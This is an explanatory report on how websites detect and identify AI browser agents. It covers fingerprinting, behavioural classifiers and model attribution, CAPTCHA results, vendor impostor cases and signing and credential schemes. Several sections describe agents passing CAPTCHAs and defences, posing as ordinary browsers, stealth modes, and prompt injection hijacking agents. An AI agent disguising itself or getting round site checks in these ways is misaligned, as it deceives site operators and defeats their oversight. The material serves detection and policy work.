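The accounts in the Reddit experiment left comments that anyone could reread months later, but an AI agent that visits an online shop may finish in three minutes and leave only entries in the shop's logs. DataDome, which sells bot protection, counted 12.5 million requests from browser-based agents on its network in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September. About a third of the September requests came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta had released that month, according to *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

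Most agents don't identify themselves in a way that a website can check. Arkose Labs, another vendor, found no verified identity in 97.7% of the sessions it classed as legitimate agents between July and September, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*. Websites have to rely on other signals for these visits.

### What a website can observe

Each visitor's browser sends a name, such as Chrome 144 on Windows, and the connection comes from a network address. Before any page loads, the visitor's software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, which varies between programs. A script on the page can read details such as the screen size and record typing, scrolling and pointer movement. The site's logs also show what the visitor did and in what order.

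How much these signals reveal depends on where the agent runs. Some agents use a browser on their company's servers, while others work inside the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in.

| Signal | Agent on a company's servers | Agent in the user's own browser |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | The agent's name or an ordinary browser's | The user's browser |
| Network address | A data centre, or a home connection used as a relay | The user's address |
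| Encryption message | Often unique to the product | Usually the same as the user's |
| Browser and device details | Often unusual | Mostly the user's |
| Typing, scrolling and pointer | The agent's | The agent's, whenever it is acting |
| Sequence of actions | The agent's | A mixture of the agent's and the user's |

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents and several older automation tools to test websites. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on servers, was easy to recognise because it always connected through one company's network, its encryption message matched no other tool's, and it reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. In a separate study, *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded the same screen size and number of cores.

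The Claude for Chrome extension used its user's address and could inherit the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in. Its encryption messages were the same as those from a person using Chrome on the same machines.

An address can also mislead a site about agents that run on servers. Skyvern and Browser Use mostly used home internet connections in the United States, spread over more than 30 networks each. Cloudflare's free bot protection let through cURL, a simple download program whose name appeared in every request. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to the good reputation of their university's addresses.

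Attempts at disguise sometimes made agents easier to detect. Browser Use's stealth mode switched from home connections to data-centre addresses, and a reputation service had flagged nearly all of them for abuse. Another tool's stealth mode reported a browser permission setting that doesn't exist in the standard.

### Typing and pointer movement

An agent inside the user's browser still has to operate the page, and most agents do this very differently from people. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and write in a forum on a test website. The agents' pointers jumped straight to their targets, while the students' moved across the page. Some agents pasted text or filled in fields without pressing any keys. Manus did type, but with an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with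 the Windows shortcut.

A classifier using only browser and device details told the seven agents and the students apart with an F1 score of 0.82. One using only behaviour scored 0.999, and one using both made no errors. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also reports 100% accuracy, for six agents, people and older crawlers. But a site often has to decide early in a visit, and after three requests the paper's classifier had an F1 score only just above 0.6.

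A perfect score on a small test does not rule out many false positives. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, which would include about 109 of the 546 human sessions. Finding no errors in 109 sessions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate of up to about 2.7%. If 1% of a shop's visitors were agents and the classifier caught them all, a false-positive rate of 2.7% would mean that only about 27% of the visitors it flagged were agents. The true rate could be higher still. Each student repeated the tasks, so the classifier may have trained on other sessions by the people it was tested on.

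The behavioural classifier also performed worse on unfamiliar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score was between 0.63 and 0.80. These scores include cases where the classifier confused one agent with another, so they don't show how often it mistook people for agents.

Adding browser and device details raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may be because the classifier learned to recognise particular computers. The agents that ran locally all used the researchers' few computers, while the students used their own. Recognising those computers would not help detect an agent running on a customer's laptop. Fayolle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same two machines for people and local agents. However, the people were the researchers themselves, so the results provide little evidence about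 false positives among strangers.

### Recognising the model behind an agent

The sequence and timing of actions can also reveal which language model controls an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use the same browser software to answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. Random guessing would identify the right model about 7% of the time. Their classifier's F1 score was above 70% for most models and 96% for the model that was easiest to identify.

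The result depended heavily on the software that connected the model to the browser. A classifier trained on visits made with one such program did little better than chance on visits made with another, though training on both restored its average F1 score to between 0.74 and 0.81. Random delays between actions also made the classifier less reliable until the researchers retrained it on visits with such delays.

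The classifier did much worse on models missing from its training data. The researchers left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier could recognize that model's visits as unfamiliar. For most models the AUC was above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. But for the model that was easiest to identify when included, the AUC was below chance on three of the four sets of tasks when it was left out. Echeverría and colleagues had found a similar weakness in bot detectors when they left out whole botnets.

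Recognizing an agent can also put its user at risk, because the operator of a hostile website who knows which model is visiting can choose an attack that works on it.

### CAPTCHAs

A site can also test visitors with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a test of 20 kinds of modern puzzles, people succeeded 93.3% of the time and every agent did much worse. By the end of that year, *COGNITION* (2025) reported that models reliably solved puzzles that mainly required recognising objects but still failed at a few kinds, such as counting dice.

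*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzles. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90%. For eight of the ten kinds, the study also checked how the model reached the answer, for instance whether it dragged a slider continuously or clicked near the centre of a target. With this check, Claude's success rate on those eight kinds fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the highest rate was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

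Even 45% may be enough for an attacker if a site allows several attempts. With success rate *p* and independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once in three tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)³.

Applying this to Gemini's rate on each kind of puzzle and averaging the results gives about 76%. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

Two complete agents, the open-source OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome when it used the model Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues installed on their test sites, including two kinds of CAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free tools. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free tools blocked only one of their seven agents, Manus, probably because it identified itself.

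CAPTCHAs also turn away people. In the 2025 test, people failed 6.7% of the time, so a site that allowed one attempt at such a puzzle would reject about one person in 15. Adding more puzzles might stop more agents, but Fayolle and colleagues point out that it could make the site much harder to use. Passing doesn't prove that the visitor is a person, since attackers can also pay people to solve puzzles for their bots.

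### Two cases from a vendor

Cequence, a company that sells bot protection, described two cases from autumn 2026 in which the declared name was false (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*).

In the first, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page and produced errors. Attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, a method called credential stuffing. If the marketplace had allowed every visit under the agent's name, it would have allowed these too. There were about one and a half times as many fake visits to this one marketplace as all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

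Hundreds of thousands of visits that do nothing except fail to sign in are much stronger evidence than one failed sign-in, which might come from a customer's agent with an old password. As with botnets, the pattern was visible only in the visits as a group.

In the second case, the reverse of the first, an agent consistently presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, automated traffic appeared on a telephone company's website. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication (an extra check such as a code sent to a phone), looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts.

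A browser update exposed this traffic. The company's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, but the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Thousands of unconnected people would be very unlikely to update that quickly, but one operator could easily update a group of browsers on its own servers.

This is good evidence of a common operator, but the company couldn't use it to identify which individual visitors were agents. Suppose that, after 48 hours, the site received 25,000 agent requests and a million customer requests a day, and 10% of the customer requests came from the new version. Flagging that version would catch 24,500 agent requests and 100,000 customer requests, a precision of about 20%. Cequence must therefore have separated this traffic some other way before calculating the 98%. The signal would also disappear for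 agents in customers' own browsers, because those agents update when the browsers do.

Cequence classed more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% only read pages or compared products. About one in seven did more, such as buying something or signing in.

Cequence also tracked a scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots. It searched websites for private keys and cloud configuration files, according to *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026). Signed requests could expose this kind of impersonation, but only if the real agent normally signs its requests.

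No independent check of these cases seems to have been published, and Cequence benefits if companies worry about impostors. The academic studies support the individual steps, showing that agents can pass as ordinary browsers, that many run in nearly identical environments on servers, and that common defences miss them. They don't show how often attackers use agents' names. In a survey by Fingerprint, another vendor, 79% of 300 leaders at US financial firms said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers, but this measures what the respondents believed they had found.

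### People posing as agents on Moltbook

People may have posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened for agents in late January 2026. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million agents, and a flaw let people post directly as any agent. Agents there had seemed to debate their own consciousness and start a religion called Crustafarianism, and the story had already spread around the world as evidence of machines acting on their own.

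Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous posts from those that people had prompted. The method uses the schedule of OpenClaw, the software behind the agents. It wakes each agent at intervals, at least four hours apart for Moltbook, to read the site and possibly post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person giving it instructions would disturb the rhythm. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts,

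CV = *σ* / *μ*,

where *μ* is the average gap and *σ* is the standard deviation. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CV of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CV of 1.3. Chu and colleagues had treated regular timing as a sign of a bot in 2010. Here every account was supposed to be a bot, and regular timing was a sign that no person was intervening.

Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous because their CV was below 0.5. Another 54.8% had a CV above 1 and were classified as human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9% were unclear. The method couldn't classify the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times.

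But an agent can also post irregularly without any human help. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time. The CV of its gaps is then √(1 − *p*). If it posts one time in four, its CV is 0.87 and Li's method classifies it as unclear. To be classified as autonomous, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. When asked about its posts, one Moltbook agent in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) said that it posts when it has something to say, "not on a schedule". An agent's description of itself is weak evidence, but OpenClaw does let agents skip a turn.

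A security shutdown could also distort the results. Li says it lasted 44 hours, though the dates and times in the paper imply about 68. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 68 would have a CV of about 1.9, so unless the calculation excludes the shutdown, an otherwise perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced.

Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or prompted, and relied mainly on the restart to validate the method. The site had cancelled every agent's login credentials, so people had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li interprets this as human-operated agents returning first. But elsewhere the paper contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular accounts after the restart to autonomous agents, which it says needed no reconnection and came back before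 people did. The timing categories were also not significantly associated with promotional language or with the characteristics of the agents' owners.

Li also reports that none of six viral topics, including Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account. However, only four of the six accounts that started these topics had been classified by timing. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts chosen at random would include none about half the time, so this result adds little evidence.

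*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) covers almost the same two weeks but gives a very different estimate: people steered about 15–20% of active posters to some degree. It removed a large amount of automated spam, then based the estimate on posting patterns and what profiles disclosed. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether all the accounts it studied were non-human. The share of human-directed accounts on Moltbook is therefore about as uncertain as the share of bots on Twitter was.

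The question of whether an agent is autonomous may not have a single answer. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts propaganda every four hours without further instructions is autonomous by Li's measure, but it is doing what its operator configured it to do. The paper also found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run spam campaigns.

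Evidence of coordination was more useful to moderators, who could act on it without deciding whether a person or a model had written the comments. Li found that four accounts had written about 32% of the comments in the initial data, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

### From automation to permission

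The telephone company faced a similar choice. It could have blocked the agent for being automated, but the agent was apparently monitoring customers' bills and looking for new phones on their behalf.

Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do, regardless of the name they give. A site can let almost anyone compare products, limit how often a visitor may try to sign in, and ask for further confirmation before a payment or a change of account details. The same rules would apply to a person with a stolen password. Cequence says that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of those attempts had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection.

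But what counts as harmless depends on the site. A shop may welcome an agent that reads its pages, while a news publisher loses advertising income if software reads an article in place of a person. A ticket site that accepts one agent buying one concert ticket may object to a thousand agents buying a thousand tickets for a reseller. The site would need to know whether the agents share an operator, so judging acts doesn't remove the need for attribution.

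The site also can't see what the customer agreed to. The telephone company's visitor completed multi-factor authentication, which showed that it had access to the customer's second factor, but not that the customer wanted the agent to order a phone or had set a limit on the price. Even clear permission from the customer may not be enough if the site forbids agents. This is an issue in the court disputes over undeclared agents.

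### Who bears the mistakes

A site that blocks agents can err by mistaking a person for an agent, or by correctly recognising an agent but blocking a purchase that a customer wanted. Only the first error is a false positive for the detector, but both can lose the shop a sale. In Fingerprint's survey, 40% of respondents said their main fear was losing customers by accidentally blocking legitimate assistants.

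The people mistaken for agents may mainly be those who use assistive software. Someone who navigates with a keyboard and a screen reader may never move the pointer, and speech-recognition software can enter a whole sentence at once. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in agents. They recruited only undergraduates as human participants and did not test users of assistive software.

Some agents also read pages much as a screen reader does. Kang and colleagues describe one that uses the accessibility tree, a simplified list of a page's buttons, links and text fields that browsers also provide to assistive software. One of their tests hides a button until the pointer passes over it, to see whether a visitor reaches it without using the pointer. A person using a screen reader might also reach it that way.

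An average false-positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits from desktop computers, 1% of them from agents, and 2% of the human visitors don't use a pointer. A rule that flags every visit without pointer movement would flag 1,000 agents and 1,980 people. Its false-positive rate would be only 2%, but it would flag every person who doesn't use a pointer, on every visit. Botometer's errors also fell mostly on certain groups.

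Asking these visitors for extra confirmation when they pay would do less damage than blocking them, provided they can complete it. A CAPTCHA that requires dragging a slider smoothly would only block them later. Some people may also use an agent because they find a website hard to operate themselves, and a site that detected agents perfectly and blocked them all would still shut these people out.

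## 2024 to 2026: identifiers and signatures for agents

A website would have less need to study pointer movements if each agent carried a reliable label showing what it was and whom to contact about it. Wikipedia's experience suggests that operators will declare their software if they benefit, but a declaration is of little use if anyone can copy it. The proposals made since 2024 therefore mostly rely on cryptography. They differ in whether they identify a company, a single running agent, a customer's account or a human being.

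### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. An ID for the whole product could not record that an attacker had hijacked a particular instance with commands hidden in a web page (a prompt injection).

The ID contains an identifier, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance, and attributes, meaning any information that the ID includes or links to. The model is an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance history of that one plane. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with these attributes:

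- a system card, in which the developer describes the system and its test results;
- a database of incidents involving the system;
- the IDs of any instances that created this one, or that it created.

Links between instances could help investigators find a user who tells an agent to run a telephone scam. In this example, the agent creates many sub-agents to make the calls, and the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of its call. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the first agent, and the company that runs that agent can look up the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the same person through internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

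The companies that run AI systems for users would issue the IDs. Users have little reason to want an ID, so demand would have to come from others, such as governments investigating fraud or websites that need to report a malfunctioning agent. To make an ID worth having, a bank could limit how many payments an agent makes without one, and a website could let an agent with one skip a CAPTCHA. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and think services should still admit agents without them.

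To rely on an ID, a website has to verify that nobody altered it on the way, that its stated author wrote it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing encryption and signing methods can help with all three, but they can't show that the author is trustworthy or that the attributes in the ID are correct. For example, Chan and colleagues found in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

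They also acknowledge other limits. People who run an agent on their own computer have no company to issue an ID, and services could lock them out. A user could lend an ID to somebody else. Websites could use IDs to follow an agent around the web, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people. If an attacker used someone else's ID, investigators who trusted the ID too much could accuse an innocent user.

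### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a narrower scheme that some companies already use. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group to develop it. According to the group's founding announcement, *WG Action*, the aim is to let automated visitors prove they belong to a particular company or product.

The scheme uses pairs of keys. The operator keeps a private key, which creates signatures, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation adds practical requirements. A visit to a shop works roughly like this:

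1. The operator publishes its public key on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request to the shop. It adds a header called Signature-Agent, which gives the address where the operator publishes its key.
3. The agent lists the parts of the request that it will sign. These must include the shop's address or the full address of the page, so that nobody can reuse the signature at another shop.
4. It adds the current time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key, signs everything with the private key, and sends the request.
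5. The shop fetches the public key from the address in the header, or uses a copy that it has stored.
6. The shop checks that the signature fits the request and has not expired. It then decides how to treat the visitor.

The check fails if someone has changed a signed part of the request or signed with a different key. Producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible.

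A valid signature may not cover the whole request. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a request from August 2025 in which OpenAI's agent signed the site's address, the path of the page, the Signature-Agent header and the method (whether the request reads a page or submits something). The agent did not sign the body of the request, which usually carries the contents of a web form. If it ordered phones through such a form, the signature would cover the submission but not the number of phones ordered.

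The signature in this example expired after an hour. Until then, anyone who obtained a copy of the request could send it to the same page again. The shop could prevent this by storing the nonce, a random value that OpenAI's agent included, and refusing any request that repeats it.

Meunier and Major state explicitly that a valid signature proves little. It shows that somebody who holds a key published at a certain address signed those parts of the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, whether anyone authorised the request or which model is in control. It does not even show that a model is involved, since an ordinary script with access to the key could sign too. If a company uses one key for all its agents, the signature can't distinguish one customer's agent from another's. A signature therefore establishes much less than the ID that Chan and colleagues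 had in mind would.

Signatures let a website recognise that today's visitor comes from the same source as yesterday's, even if the network address has changed. The operator can also replace its keys without losing its record, because the website identifies it by the web address where it publishes them.

### Standards, drafts and adoption

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is little evidence that it has support. A working group may later adopt it, and it becomes a standard only after further review. The proposals for agents were at quite different stages when the IETF met in San Francisco in November 2026.

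The general method for signing parts of a web request has been a published standard since 2024. The Web Bot Auth protocol, which applies it to bots and agents, became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026. A separate group was further along with its draft on credentials that let a running program prove its identity to other systems. According to notes from the IETF's July meeting, the draft was already in its final round of comments within the group, and its editors hoped to finish before November.

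Other proposals were at an earlier stage. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual draft from June, defines a standard description that a bot's operator could publish. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, proposes a far more ambitious system that would link every action an agent takes to its owner. This proposal, also an individual draft, was due to expire on 3 December 2026 unless its author renewed it.

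The working group's adoption of Web Bot Auth did not settle whether it is a good idea. At a meeting in Montreal a year earlier, several participants asked what problem it was supposed to solve (IETF, 2025). The chairs dropped the planned presentations of detailed proposals, and one of them, David Schinazi, concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter. Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address. They could not sign with it, but this could cause confusion about whose key it is. The 2026 draft describes an additional check in which the key holder also signs the published list.

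Few figures exist on how many agents sign their requests. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 products in their index, ChatGPT Agent, did so. Arkose Labs's figures for July to September 2026 imply that at most 2.3% of legitimate agents' sessions were signed, assuming the company counted a valid signature as verification. These figures cover only Arkose's customers, and Arkose itself decided which sessions came from legitimate agents.

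Some large companies have built support for the protocol, and a post copied on enggist names Vercel, Shopify and Visa. But this doesn't show how much of their traffic is signed. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching the company's customers' sites is automated, but that figure doesn't measure adoption either, because it includes visitors that don't sign.

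### Showing what the user allowed

The telephone company in the last section could not tell whether its customer had wanted the agent to order a phone, and a signature from the agent's operator would not have helped. A delegation credential is meant to fill this gap. It works like a letter of authority:

1. The customer signs a statement that names the agent's public key, what the agent may do, any limits, and an expiry date.
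2. The agent sends the statement along with its order and signs the order with its own key.
3. The telephone company checks both signatures, checks that the statement names this agent's key, and compares the order with the limits.

If the statement permits one phone for up to $600 before Friday, the company can refuse an order for two phones or for one at $900. If an agent hands the job to a sub-agent, it can add a second signed statement with the same limits or tighter ones. The company then checks every statement in the chain.

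How much the credential proves depends on who holds the customer's key. If the agent's operator keeps the key and signs for the customer, the credential is no better evidence than the operator's own word. It is better evidence if the customer's bank or phone asks for confirmation before signing. But even then, the company can check only the limits. An attacker who hijacked the agent could have it order the wrong phone for $599, and every signature would be valid.

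Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their protocol altogether. One attempt to add it is MCPI, which W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) describe as a framework for agent identity, delegation and accountability. Its developers demonstrated it to a community group at W3C, the web standards body. (At the same meeting the group banned bots from its mailing list.)

Hood's draft would also record what happened afterwards. Each agent gets an identifier computed from a founding document that names its owner. Whenever the agent acts, the system writes a signed record of the action and any decision that authorised it, and includes the hash of the agent's previous record. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing the text almost certainly changes the code. With *R*ₙ for the contents of the *n*th record,

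*h*ₙ = hash(*R*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If somebody later edits record 5, its hash will no longer match the one stored in record 6, so an auditor would notice the change. The hashes would not reveal a record that was false from the start.

The draft also requires every request to carry an identifier for the owner that points to a document stating the owner's legal identity. The identifier stays the same for as long as the agent operates, so websites could compare their logs to track an owner across sites.

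### Recognising a user without a name

A shop that wants to keep out one abusive customer doesn't need to know who the customer is. It only needs to recognise them next time. An agent's operator could make this possible with a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code that stays the same whenever a user's agent returns to one site but is different at every other site. One way to compute it is

ID = *H*(*k*, user, site),

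where *H* is a hash function and *k* is a secret that only the operator knows. A florist might always see one customer as 7F3A, and a bookshop might always see the same customer as C210. The two shops can't match these codes, though they could still match the customer's email address if both had it. The operator can link all of the visits.

Such codes would help with what Cloudflare calls transitive trust, the problem that a website may trust the operator of an agent service but not everyone who uses it. Suppose a service has a million users and 100 of them abuse a website. If the site can see only the service's signature, it has to either tolerate the 100 or block the 999,900 honest users too. With a code for each user, the site could block only the 100, as long as the service assigned the codes honestly and made it hard for blocked users to return with new accounts. Cloudflare is experimenting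 with a way for operators to pass on information about the user behind a request.

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID does not require the agent's operator to cooperate. Cloudflare calculates it from the username that a visitor enters on a website's login page, and the result is different for each site. Jin-Hee Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that the company does not store the username itself. A site owner can then look at one account's activity and block it, according to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*.

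The feature was not designed only for agents, but Cloudflare connected it to personal agents in November 2026. AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026) reports that site owners can now see which personal agents have acted for an account. If an attacker uses an agent on somebody's account, the site owner can write a rule against that account's Hashed User ID without affecting other users' agents.

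This works only for visitors who sign in, and it recognises an account rather than a person, so someone with ten accounts has ten Hashed User IDs. If a thief has taken over an account, blocking every request from it also locks out the rightful owner. The site could avoid that by blocking only the agent's requests, if it can tell them from the owner's.

Both kinds of identifier also let a website build a long history of one user, even without knowing the user's name. Cloudflare has proposed anonymous credentials to prevent this. A user's software would prove that it holds a valid credential and has not exceeded a limit, such as 50 requests an hour, without revealing which user the credential belongs to. According to Cloudflare, a site could even block a particular malicious user this way without identifying or tracking anyone.

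### Agents that are copied or merged

Identifiers for agents have a difficulty that tail numbers don't, because nobody can copy an aircraft in a second. Chan and colleagues work through what should happen to an instance's ID in several situations:

- **Branching.** A user asks for a second answer to the same question and continues the conversation from both answers. The two branches can now behave differently, so each gets its own ID, linked to the original.
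- **Reloading.** A user reopens a saved session. The instance keeps its old ID, because its earlier behaviour is still relevant.
- **Merging.** A program combines two instances into one. The result gets a new ID with links to both, since the originals may carry on separately.
- **Retraining.** A user trains the underlying model further. The part of the ID that stands for the system changes, and links to the old one.

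The company that runs the agents can follow these rules only if it knows what users have done with them. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, which creates a copy with a new ID and no link to the original. A user can also write a program that combines agents from two companies, and neither company would know.

These details matter if websites judge agents by their past. An unlinked copy of an agent that has caused ten incidents would start with a clean record, although it might go on to do the same things. If a thousand copies shared the same ID, an incident caused by one would count against the other 999.

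The question largely doesn't arise for Web Bot Auth, because a company's agents can all sign with the same key however many times they are copied. Hood's chain of records might expose some copying, because two copies that continued from the same point would each produce a record naming the same predecessor. But an auditor would have to see both records to notice.

### Proving that a visitor is a person

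With personhood credentials, people prove that they are people, and agents need no label. In a typical design, an issuer meets applicants or checks their documents, and gives each person one credential. The holder's software can then prove to a website that the holder has a valid credential without revealing who they are. Chan and colleagues point out that such a proof identifies a unique person anonymously but gives a website no information about AI systems. They suggested using CAPTCHAs to decide who must show an agent ID until stronger proofs of personhood are available. Some agents have since got past CAPTCHAs, which makes this a weak stopgap.

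The main advantage of a personhood credential is that it can limit how many accounts one person runs. If a social network allowed one account per credential, someone who wanted a thousand accounts would need a thousand people's credentials. That would be a serious obstacle to the AI swarms that some researchers fear. But the credentials would not show that people wrote the posts, because a holder could let an agent use their credential or rent it to someone running many accounts.

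The approach puts the burden on people, who are still the great majority of wanted visitors on most sites. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors, of whom 1% are agents, and 3% of the people have no credential. If the shop admitted only visitors with a credential, it would turn away 2,970 people to stop at most 1,000 agents. A detector with a false-positive rate of 3% would turn away the same number of people. The people without credentials probably wouldn't be a random 3%, since they would include those who lack documents or don't trust the issuer.

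### Four test cases

The table shows what each scheme would contribute if four visitors arrived at an online shop: an honest agent that signs its requests, an impostor using that agent's name, a visitor belonging to a thief who has stolen the agent operator's private key, and an agent that never signs.

| Visitor | Signed request | Delegation credential | Hashed User ID | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
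| Honest signed agent | Shows the source of the key | Shows what the customer allowed | Separates this customer's account from others | Shows that a person lent a credential, if one did |
| Impostor using its name | Exposes it, if the real agent always signs | Missing | Recognises the account, if it signs in | Stops it, unless it has obtained one |
| Thief with the operator's key | Passes | Missing, unless the thief has one too | Recognises the account, if it signs in | Stops it, unless it has obtained one |
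| Agent that never signs | Shows nothing | Usually missing | Recognises the account, if it signs in | Stops it only if the shop asks everyone |

A signature lets an online shop identify an honest agent without guessing. The shop can't mistake it for a person or another company's agent, and doesn't have to retrain a detector when the agent's browser changes. But the signature remains valid even if hidden instructions in a product review hijack the agent. The shop may also use the signature to block the agent, which gives the operator a reason to stop signing.

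Signatures work best against impostors. The attackers who tried stolen passwords at a marketplace under the name of a consumer AI agent could not have signed their requests with the agent operator's key. But a missing signature exposes an impostor only if the real agent signs all its requests. Suppose the agent sends 10,000 requests and signs 90% of them, while impostors send 500 under its name. If the marketplace rejects all unsigned requests, it stops the 500 from impostors but also 1,000 genuine ones, a precision of about 33%.

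An impostor could also register a web address that resembles the real operator's and publish its own key there. Its signatures would be valid, so the shop would have to notice that the address was wrong. To do that, it needs a list of the correct addresses, maintained by the shop or by someone else.

A stolen key defeats the check, because the thief can sign new requests as easily as the operator can. A short expiry time doesn't help, since it only stops people from reusing old requests. The operator has to notice the theft, publish a new key and remove the old one, and the shop then has to fetch the new list. If the operator takes two days to notice and the shop refreshes its stored keys once a day, the thief has up to about three days. During that time, the shop's logs attribute the thief's requests to the operator. This is a good reason to follow Chan and colleagues' advice that an ID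 should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

Meunier and Major's protocol lets every visitor choose whether to sign, so a shop still needs detection to find the agents that don't. Detection becomes less precise as more of the other agents sign. The detector in the first section flagged about 12 people for every agent it caught when 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 visitors were agents. If 800 of those agents start to sign, the detector catches 80% of the remaining 200, or 160, and still flags 9,900 people, about 62 for every agent it catches.

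The remaining 200 may well include more of the agents the shop has reason to worry about, so catching each one could matter more. But signatures from honest agents don't help customers the detector flags by mistake. Treating every unsigned visitor with more suspicion would make things worse for these customers, because people don't sign their requests either.

Only the Hashed User ID works in much the same way for all four visitors, because it relies on the shop's own accounts, not on anything the agent sends about itself. It does not work for visitors who browse or buy without signing in.

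### Identity as a basis for admission

At the meeting in Montreal, Alissa Cooper asked whether site owners care about a bot's identity or only use it as a stand-in for the bot's behaviour. She considered identity a poor stand-in. Reyzelman (2026) similarly objects in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer shows who is making a request but not whether to allow it. Cloudflare, which employs one of the protocol's two editors, has itself written that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that site owners need to know about intent and behaviour.

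Behaviour is hard to judge from a single visit, and without an identifier, every visit from a new network address looks like a first visit. A stable identifier lets a site judge a bot on its behaviour over many visits. Martin Thomson described the purpose of Web Bot Auth as reputation, which would let sites offer better service to bots with a good record. A site could raise its limits for a crawler that had kept to them for a year. If the crawler then started to overload the site, the owner would know what to block and might know whom to contact.

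This argument is stronger for good reputations than for bad ones, because an operator with a good record wants to keep its identifier, while one that sites have blocked can abandon it. Meunier and Major accept this and write that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A new web address costs a few dollars, so a site would be unwise to trust an unknown signer much more than an unsigned visitor. Blocking a signature works best against a company with customers and a reputation to protect.

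Reputation also favours operators that are already large. Mark Nottingham, who supported the original idea, acknowledged the risk of centralisation as bots build reputations over time. Daniel Gillmor expected the result to be a fast lane for well-resourced providers if the contest between sites and hidden bots continued. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticises Cloudflare's list of approved agents for the same reason. An operator has to apply and meet a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive agents. A volunteer whose agent visits a few hundred sites a month might never qualify. The value of a listing also depends on what the list's maintainer checks, which can change, as it did with Twitter's verified badge.

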